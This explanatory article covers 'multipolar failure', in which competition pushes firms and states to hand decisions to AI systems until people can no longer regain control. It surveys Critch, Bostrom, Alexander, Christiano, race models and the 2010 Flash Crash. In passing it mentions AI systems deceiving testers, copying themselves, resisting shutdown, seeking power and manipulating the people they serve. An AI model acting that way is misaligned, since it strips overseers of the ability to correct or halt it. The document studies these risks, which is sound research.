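# Multipolar failure: how competing AI systems in an economy could end human control without a single rogue system

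## What multipolar failure means

Multipolar failure is a hypothetical catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many companies and states equipped with AI, none of which dominates the others or is the main cause. In this scenario, competitors hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because a firm or ministry that keeps people in charge of every decision is slower and more expensive to run than its rivals. Eventually the systems deal mostly with one another. People lose track of what the systems are collectively doing, the systems stop needing people, and when people finally want to halt them, they can't. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone wanting the result. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several such stories, in which humanity dies out although "no single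 source of human or automated agency is the cause".

### One power or many

Critch took the word "multipolar" from the jargon of AI forecasting, where it describes a world with several AI-enabled superpowers. In a unipolar scenario, a single AI system or actor gains decisive power. AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario more simply, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Neither definition implies a bad outcome, and "multipolar failure" refers only to the multipolar scenarios that end badly. Today's world is multipolar, since several AI companies in several countries compete, and one can reasonably prefer it to a world in which one company or government has won.

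It can be hard to count the separate actors in an economy when many of them use the same AI model. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A hundred banks that run on the same model are still a hundred actors as long as each bank decides for itself what to do with the model and the model's maker cannot steer them all, though they may all make the same mistake at the same time.

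Whether a failure is unipolar or multipolar is a separate question from whether it involves a rogue AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the standard argument about AI systems that turn against people. The argument is that companies will be able to build systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; that they will have strong incentives to do so; that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power and eventually disempower humanity permanently. He put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. His argument does not require a single dominant system, since the power-seeking of many could add up, but it does require systems that work against people. Multipolar failure in its pure form does not require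 such systems, so Carlsmith's percentages do not estimate its probability.

### Obedient systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account, with little or no human oversight. (Critch also calls people and companies "agents".) Researchers call an AI agent aligned when it uses its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues point out that these humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. Single-single alignment is the narrowest case, in which one AI system does what its one user or owner wants.

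Every AI system in an economy could obey its owner and the economy could still be in trouble. For example, two rival freight companies might each instruct an AI agent to win contracts within the law. Both agents could follow their instructions and still bid delivery times down until nobody has time to check the loads. Critch's critics pressed him hardest on whether the owners of such obedient systems would notice the danger and agree to stop.

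### Losing control without a rebellion

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It distinguishes two ways of losing control.

In active loss of control, the more familiar kind, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop exercising control, even though the systems don't resist it. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to check properly, or people may trust the systems and have no rule requiring them to check. Bengio adds the most important cause for multipolar failure, that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more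 than they would otherwise choose.

The 2026 edition keeps the distinction, but it covers the passive kind in a footnote and a glossary entry and devotes its section on loss of control to the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also restates both kinds but examines only active loss of control that no human intended. Much of the evidence that researchers collect under the heading "loss of control", such as models deceiving their testers or copying themselves to another server in a laboratory, therefore concerns a different danger from multipolar failure.

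There is some evidence on passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Both findings concern individuals doing single tasks. They don't establish whether such effects could accumulate until a society stops exercising control, the slow version of which later writers call gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues class the idea of wider societal effects as highly speculative.

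In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. This requires working ways to sense what is happening, make decisions and intervene, as well as the freedom to change one's goals later. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. Control can also vary by level and by who holds it. On this view, a bank's board may have lost control of individual loans but kept control of the budget, and the board may be in control while the bank's customers are not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and the lowest level of its scale includes even a chatbot getting round a guardrail.

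### When a loss cannot be undone

Multipolar failure lies at the far end of that scale, where people cannot regain the control they have lost. They may be unable to stop the systems because no working way to shut them down exists, because nobody knows which of ten thousand interlocking services to switch off, or because something defends the systems. Or they may be able to shut the systems down but not dare to, because by then they depend on them for food and electricity. The 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues covers both situations, since it includes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for handling emergencies on the difference between those two conditions. It also notes that even if regaining control is impossible, humanity need not go extinct and might live on indefinitely at the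 margins.

Dependence is the easier of the two to underestimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If a city's hospitals handed the ordering of drugs to AI agents, the pharmacists could take the work back over a weekend in the first year. Ten years later, the pharmacists who knew how might have retired, and the wholesalers might accept orders only from machines. The hospitals could still shut the agents off, but taking the work back would then take a year, and patients would go without drugs in the meantime.

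A loss of control is unrecoverable, in the sense the argument needs, when the people who would have to endure the reversal could not survive it, or when no remaining institution could organise it. A loss that people could reverse by enduring one bad year does not qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses limited permissions and tested response procedures, which can keep recovery possible. These safeguards cost money to maintain, so a firm under competitive pressure has a reason to let them lapse.

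Multipolar failure differs from the harm that markets do every day, as when factories pollute, lenders mislead their customers, or companies merge and raise prices. In the economist's sense, a market fails when a producer's costs leave out the harm its product does to others. Bengio and colleagues see ample room for that in AI, where harms may be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace. But courts, regulators and voters can still act against a polluting factory, often late and sometimes quite well, whereas multipolar failure would take away their ability to act.

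Corporations have pursued profit at people's expense for centuries without ending human control, but they have relied on people to do it. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that although corporations outdo individuals at many things, human abilities still constrain them and human values still guide them, in ways that would not hold for a fully non-human corporation. A firm today needs staff who turn up and managers who can live with what they are doing. If firms stop needing them, the past becomes much weaker evidence that human control will last.

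### A race to the bottom in numbers

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a safeguard because the others do. Sensible firms can end up in such a race.

Suppose 100 firms use AI to make decisions about loans, prices or deliveries, and pay people to review those decisions. A firm that drops the review gains $3 million a year, but it also lets more errors into markets that all the firms share, which costs every firm, itself included, $50,000 a year. Its net gain is $2.95 million. Its choice doesn't affect the losses that other firms cause it, so it gains this much however many of them drop the review. Every firm therefore drops it. Each then gains $3 million but loses $5 million to the errors of all 100 firms, which leaves it $2 million a year worse off than if they had all kept the review.

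| Firms that have dropped review | Result for a firm that kept it | Result for a firm that dropped it | Sum over all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 2.95 | −2 |
| 50 | −2.50 | 0.50 | −100 |
| 60 | −3.00 | 0 | −120 |
| 99 | −4.95 | −1.95 | −198 |
| 100 | – | −2.00 | −200 |

Until the sixtieth firm drops its review, the race looks like success to the firms that have dropped theirs, because they are better off than when they began and only the careful firms have lost anything. After that every firm is below zero, yet the last careful firm would still improve its position from −4.95 to −2 by dropping its review. This can happen even if the executives understand the table perfectly and their AI systems do exactly what they want. It also does not matter which firm moves first, a feature that Critch generalised in his idea of a robust agent-agnostic process.

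Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure on AI developers, since a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments can face similar pressure when they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

Whether firms race to the bottom or to the top depends on what they gain and lose, however. In the example, a firm that drops the review gains 3 and does 5 in damage, but bears only a hundredth of that damage. If courts made it pay for all of the damage, it would lose more than it gained, and no firm would drop the review. Customers willing to pay extra for checked decisions could have the same effect. Critch himself cites policy researchers who found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and who expect the effects of competition to vary by industry. With AI, it is unsettled how much of the damage the firm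 would bear. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits harms for which model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

The example also lacks the irreversibility that would make it a catastrophe. The firms can still rehire their reviewers, who know their trade and can read the decisions. A regulator that fined each firm 3 for dropping the review would bring all hundred back to 0, leaving them better off. Restaurants that cut corners on kitchen hygiene to compete could be in the same position.

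### The four links of the argument

To get from the hundred firms to multipolar failure, the full argument must establish four links.

1. Competition rewards less oversight. Firms and states that cut human review have to win often enough, and for long enough, to pull the rest along in spite of liability, customers and law. The hundred firms illustrate the mechanism and give no idea of its strength in any real market.
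2. The resulting system becomes opaque. One negligent regulator is not enough here, since a government can replace a regulator. The people who might intervene must be unable to follow what the systems are jointly doing.
3. The system comes to work without people. While it needs human labour, money or consent, people can withhold them. The Production Web stories of 2021 are an attempt to imagine how that leverage might disappear.
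4. People can no longer stop it, either because they have no means to or because stopping it would destroy what they live on.

AI companies offer an early example of the second link. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that human oversight will weaken as these companies pass more abstract research tasks to AI agents, and that this could begin now, without any runaway improvement in the technology. It quotes a warning from OpenAI that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". The warning is a company's forecast about a single industry, its own. An economy is opaque in a different way, because every firm might understand its own systems while no one understands how all the systems work together.

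The links also reinforce one another. Reviewers who cannot follow a decision add to its cost but do little for its safety, so opacity makes it harder to justify paying them, which strengthens the first link. But the chain can break at any point, and the severity of the harm depends on where. If only the first link holds, the economy becomes shoddier and more accident-prone, which ordinary law can repair. An opaque economy that still needs people could do enormous damage, much as a financial crash does, but it would stop if its workers went home. Even an economy that ran by itself would leave people a way back, provided that they had a working switch and could bear the consequences of using it. The evidence is weaker for the later links. Anyone can watch firms decide how much review to pay for, but no economy has yet run without people, so the case for the last two links rests on scenarios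 and analogies.

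## Earlier ideas about competition that no one controls, up to 2020

The worry that competition could lead to an outcome nobody chose is older than today's AI industry. In his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that could copy and edit themselves like software, with nobody regulating the copying. Minds that spent all their time on earning and multiplying would outcompete minds that spent some of it on friendship, play or art, so those pastimes could disappear even if nobody disliked them.

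*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) discusses Bostrom's scenario in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to external programs that are not conscious. Each handover might make a person more productive, but eventually no conscious being would be left to benefit. The same post compares AI systems with Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a laboratory where only copying speed mattered. AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might similarly outcompete those that try to protect people. The analogy leaves out much of an economy, including courts and customers.

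Bostrom returned to the subject in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on multipolar scenarios. He argued that if machine workers are cheap to copy, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, and people can then live only on capital or on the generosity of those who own it. Some of these workers might be emulations, software copies of human brains. In a passage titled *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he asked whether they would suffer or enjoy their work, and warned readers not to answer by simply imagining themselves in the job. Bostrom also doubted that such a world would stay multipolar, because one power might later unite it by treaty or by force.

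### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave the general pattern its popular name. He described "multipolar traps", in which competitors for one thing can each get ahead by sacrificing some other value. He took the image of Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and used it to stand for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. According to the passages collected in *Notes From Moloch*, he found the image useful because it brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

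His examples include overfishing, arms races, and governments that cut taxes to lure business from one another. The incentives are much the same as for the hundred firms that drop human review. He added an account of why such traps have not already ruined everything. Competitors often have resources to spare, physical limits restrict how far they can go, and sometimes they manage to coordinate. Technology can use up the spare resources and remove the limits, but it can also make coordination easier, so whether it makes the traps worse overall is an open question.

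Critics replied that Alexander assumed people are entirely selfish, and that a little concern for others would get them out of many of the traps. How much concern is needed depends on the case. Among the hundred firms, an owner would keep the review only if she gave other firms' losses at least about 60% of the weight she gives her own. A little concern wouldn't be enough there, but a fine or a reputation to protect might be.

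Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a single entity powerful enough to hold competition in check on behalf of human values. Bostrom had likewise looked to a "singleton" in his 2004 paper, meaning a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Both remedies replace the multipolar danger with a unipolar one, since the outcome then depends on what the single power wants.

### A closed loop of companies

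Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes what an economy might look like if competition pushed humans out of it entirely. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who buys one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each replacement raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could grow for centuries without benefiting anyone.

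To show how it might sustain itself, Alexander imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever. The loop grows if each robot produces more steel than it takes to replace it, and runs down if it produces less. For example, if a robot produces ten tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes two tonnes, each robot yields enough steel for five successors. A real loop would also need electricity, spare parts and land, all of which people currently own or sell.

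Alexander then argued against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that pays no one. Tracing the shares far enough also leads to a human owner. The remaining possibility is that the economy drifts away from human wants by accident. If each company in a chain of a hundred is slightly off from what the company before it wants, the last may be very far from anything a human wants. As an example, he cited a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and said he wasn't sure whose needs they would serve.

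One of his readers doubted that an economy could do without consumers, since a few million very rich owners would still buy things even after mass unemployment. A sector that produces only for itself also tends to run out of buyers, and people then call it a bubble. These are good objections to a loop that arises while people hold the money, but they are weaker if people remain owners on paper and cannot direct what they own.

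Alexander's deeper worry was that governments would struggle to control automated companies. He imagined an automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays strangers a bounty for running its software. A government could arrest the programmer, but to destroy the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. An automated company much cleverer than its regulators would also find the loopholes in their rules. The political problem of regulating companies would then become the technical problem of building AI with good goals, which he considered much harder.

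He did not expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He offered the ascended economy as the likely result if AI improved gradually instead. His essay describes a mechanism for the third link of the argument for multipolar failure, that the system comes to work without people, but gives no evidence that the mechanism would start.

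### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had meanwhile put the race to the bottom into mathematics. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number spread evenly between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
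- A team's score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 *− s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 *− e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

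Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by 1, so *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Its expected payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it loses to an equally careful rival. The difference is *se*, so the higher chance of winning adds *εse*/*µ* to its expected payoff. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects cancel when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance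 of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*e*(*n −* 1) + 1), capped at 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risks than more capable ones.

If everyone knows everything, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must go below *s − Δ*, so it can expect at most *s − Δ* from winning, against *s*(1 − *e*) from staying behind. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ/e*, so the leader settles at that level, or at total safety if *Δ* exceeds *e*. A leader with a narrow advantage therefore takes large risks even though it wins.

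Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| *µ* | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher *µ*. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

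Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that condition, since people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Secrecy is not necessarily a good policy, though, because they point out that it can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements that would take them out of the equilibrium altogether.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions. Safety work always slows a team down, which rules out customers who prefer a safer product and safety research that also improves the system. The race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no regulator punishes carelessness. A disaster is as bad for the team that caused it as for everyone else, which makes the teams more cautious than firms that can leave the damage to others. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the directions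 in which they move are informative.

The model's most important assumption for multipolar failure is that the race ends with one AI and only the winner's precautions matter, so a careless loser does no harm. It supports the claim that competition weakens safeguards, but the disaster it describes is unipolar. An economy in which hundreds of careless systems stay in use side by side needs a different analysis.

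### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019 most discussions of AI policy sorted risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and the environment they act in.

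Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway network in 1914 as a historical example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

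AI could change the structure, for instance by making it easier to track missile submarines. A state that feared for its deterrent might then strike early in a crisis, starting a war that might not involve any AI weapons. The existing structure also affects how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

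The structural perspective differs from the misuse and accident perspectives on whether the outcome would have changed if one person had acted differently. If a better engineer or a kinder user would have prevented the harm, it can fairly be called an accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would have stayed roughly the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

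In practice the categories overlap, because most disasters involve a mixture of bad incentives, incompetence and malice. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and a braver engineer might well have prevented it. It is therefore more useful to ask how structure contributes to any risk than to treat structural risks as a third category. Critch counted structural risk among the forerunners of his own idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, but he thought that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the feedback that keeps a harmful process going once it exists.

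### When several systems optimise at once

Engineers had long known that a single AI system can meet its stated objective without doing what its designers intended, for example by returning an empty list when told to sort one. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) described five types of failure that can occur when several such systems interact. Three involve an opponent who exploits gaps in a system's model, feeds it false data, or takes over the computer it runs on. The other two, accidental steering and coordination failure, can happen without anyone intending harm.

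Accidental steering happens when systems jointly push the world past a threshold that none of them can detect. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent controls one quantity, and raising the total benefits everyone up to a threshold, then does harm. For example, suppose ten fishing fleets work separate coasts and the fish population can sustain a total catch of 100. The population survives if each fleet lands 9 but collapses if each lands 11, even though every fleet made only a modest change and saw only its own coast. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at millions of dollars.

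In a coordination failure, agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. Manheim describes agents that bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend their remaining money on using it. Bidding only determines who gets the resource, so the money spent on bids is wasted. The obedient agents of the two freight companies worked for rivals, but this waste can occur even if all the agents have the same goal.

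He considered such failures unavoidable to some degree. A system can fully control its environment only if its model is as complex as that environment, and an environment that contains other learning systems is very complex. Adding a third player to a hand of Texas hold 'em multiplies the number of possible deals about a thousandfold, even before counting bets and bluffs. The usual precautions also work less well here. An agent built to settle for a good result instead of the best one is less likely to pursue its goal too far, but this neither protects it from other agents nor prevents failures that arise between agents. He noted that many systems already ran too fast for humans to supervise.

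Manheim did not claim that these failures would end human control. He called those seen so far "minimally disruptive" and accepted the arguments that a single dominant AI is the more important source of existential risk. His examples show that such harm does not require advanced AI, but the fleets and bidders in them could still stop and talk to each other.

### Getting what can be measured

*Meditations on Moloch* described values that lose out because they put the people who hold them at a competitive disadvantage. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described values that lose out because they are hard to measure. Trial and error works well for a goal that can be measured quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning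 to widen this gap, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that raise a measured score.

Companies already pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and police forces try to reduce complaints as a proxy for safety. As the systems that pursue these proxies grow more capable, Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from the goals they represent. Profit would increasingly come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints would fall because the police suppress them. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has made a difference.

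People have always dealt with misleading statistics, usually by changing the measure. Christiano agrees that this will work for a while. But as the economy becomes more complex, people will need automated systems to find the corrections too, and those systems will pursue measurable goals of their own. A state that tries to slow this process will fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for some time and serious observers will disagree about whether the trend is bad. He calls this ending a "whimper". The second part of his post describes a "bang", in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once humanity could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

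The first part describes a more disturbing form of opacity, the second link of the argument, because pressure to show good news also distorts the instruments people would use to notice the problem. The AI systems in this story are not obedient, however. Christiano introduced both parts as what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means making AI systems try to do what their users want. An adviser that manipulates the investor it works for is not trying to do what that investor wants. Christiano offered no data and wrote that none of his concerns was new. In 2021 he responded to Critch's stories with one of his own.

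### One or many on each side

None of these writers had set out to map where researchers were working and where they were not. Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger attempted that in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES. They described the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems, and sorted it by whether there is one or more than one on each side. The examples in this grid are only illustrations:

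| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | A firm and its accounting assistant | A firm and its fleet of purchasing agents |
| **Many people or organisations** | A city's residents and one traffic system | Rival firms and states, each with systems of its own |

Single-single alignment belongs in the top left corner, where most technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated. Critch thought the bottom right corner was neglected, partly because companies have less incentive to fund work on it. They have a commercial reason to solve single-single alignment, since an assistant that ignores its owner is hard to sell. But harm that arises between many companies' systems falls largely on everyone else, and no single company can fix it by improving its own product. He also expected the single-single situation to be brief. Once one organisation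 can safely delegate to a powerful system, others will want systems too, which may leave little time to work out how all of them should deal with each other.

The usual reply is that a single powerful system with the wrong goals could be fatal by itself, so solving the problem of many systems first would achieve nothing. This argument is about which problem to solve first, and one can accept it and still think that the bottom right corner, interactions among many people and many systems, received too little attention. However, the case for that corner lacked a concrete scenario of how such interactions could lead to extinction. Critch later remarked that the essay that followed ARCHES, on which areas of AI research matter most for human survival, stressed these interactions without providing one.

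## What automated markets have shown since 2010

Critch and Krueger thought researchers had neglected the case where many organisations each run their own AI systems. Simpler automated systems owned by rival firms have interacted in financial markets since well before 2010, and software now sets many retail prices too. The record of these systems helps show whether the people involved could follow what was happening, whether any single system was responsible, and whether people regained control.

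### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no news could explain it. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to publish a reconstruction. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report, which gives the sequence of events in New York time.

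Investors were already worried about European government debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also withdrawing from the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

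At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of at least this size once in the previous year. For that sale it used manual trades and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

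High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much, were among the first buyers and accumulated about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell by 3%. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the total volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The program measured only volume, so it could not distinguish new buyers from traders passing the same contracts around. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program like this has a target of selling 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by reselling to each other, the target doubles to 18,000, even though no more investors want to own the contracts.

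Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and their price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

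At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds, without waiting for an official. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard is meant to stop chains of orders in which each sale triggers the next and the price moves too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened with an auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the price recovered.

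Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used programs that paused after a large price move, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew together that some shares had no serious buyers left. Some firms went back to manual trading and could not keep up with the volume. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids, which firms had posted only because they had to quote some price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

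By about 3:00, staff had checked their data, buyers had returned and most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

The fast traders' programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts, and compared the 16 most active fast traders on 6 May with the same accounts on the three days before. They found little evidence that these traders changed how they bought and sold while the price was falling. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. Slower intermediaries did trade differently on 6 May, and some stayed out altogether. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko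 and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by reaching the available offers before everyone else. The same trading pattern had not done such damage the day before, when nobody was trying to sell 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes.

### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems in which ordinary behaviour can turn into disaster this quickly. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, whereas a university is not, because a cancelled lecture has little effect on the rest of the timetable. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for their operators to foresee how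 the parts will interact.

On 6 May, the E-mini market had both properties. Each sale affected the next within seconds, and the designers of one firm's program did not know how the others worked. The exchange's five-second pause introduced some slack. Although a person could hardly read a screen in that time, the pressure to sell eased and new offers to buy arrived.

The pauses at individual firms had nearly the opposite effect. The exchange stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, but a firm that paused its own program removed a potential buyer while everyone else's sell orders kept arriving. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, notes that shares of Accenture, 3M and Procter & Gamble kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover. A precaution that works for one firm can therefore fail when every firm takes it, unless someone coordinates it across the market.

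### The dispute over causes

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" on the day the official report came out. But the report gave the fund's sale a central role, and Fortune (2016) describes wide criticism of that explanation, including from the Chicago exchange.

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to move the price. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the market on the day of the crash, between 20 and 29% of all sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao admitted to the manipulation, and the court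 ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other market cheats.

However, Sarao's guilt does not establish what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues studied the full record of orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find the data consistent with the fund's sale in an already unsettled market as the cause. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, by the finance researcher Albert Menkveld (2017), reports that seconds before the fall, prices for the same shares began to differ unusually widely between exchanges, which suggests that arbitrageurs were no longer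 trading between them. A large seller in Chicago would then have had to rely on buyers there. The published version of his work with Bart Yueshen, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence for this as "suggestive".

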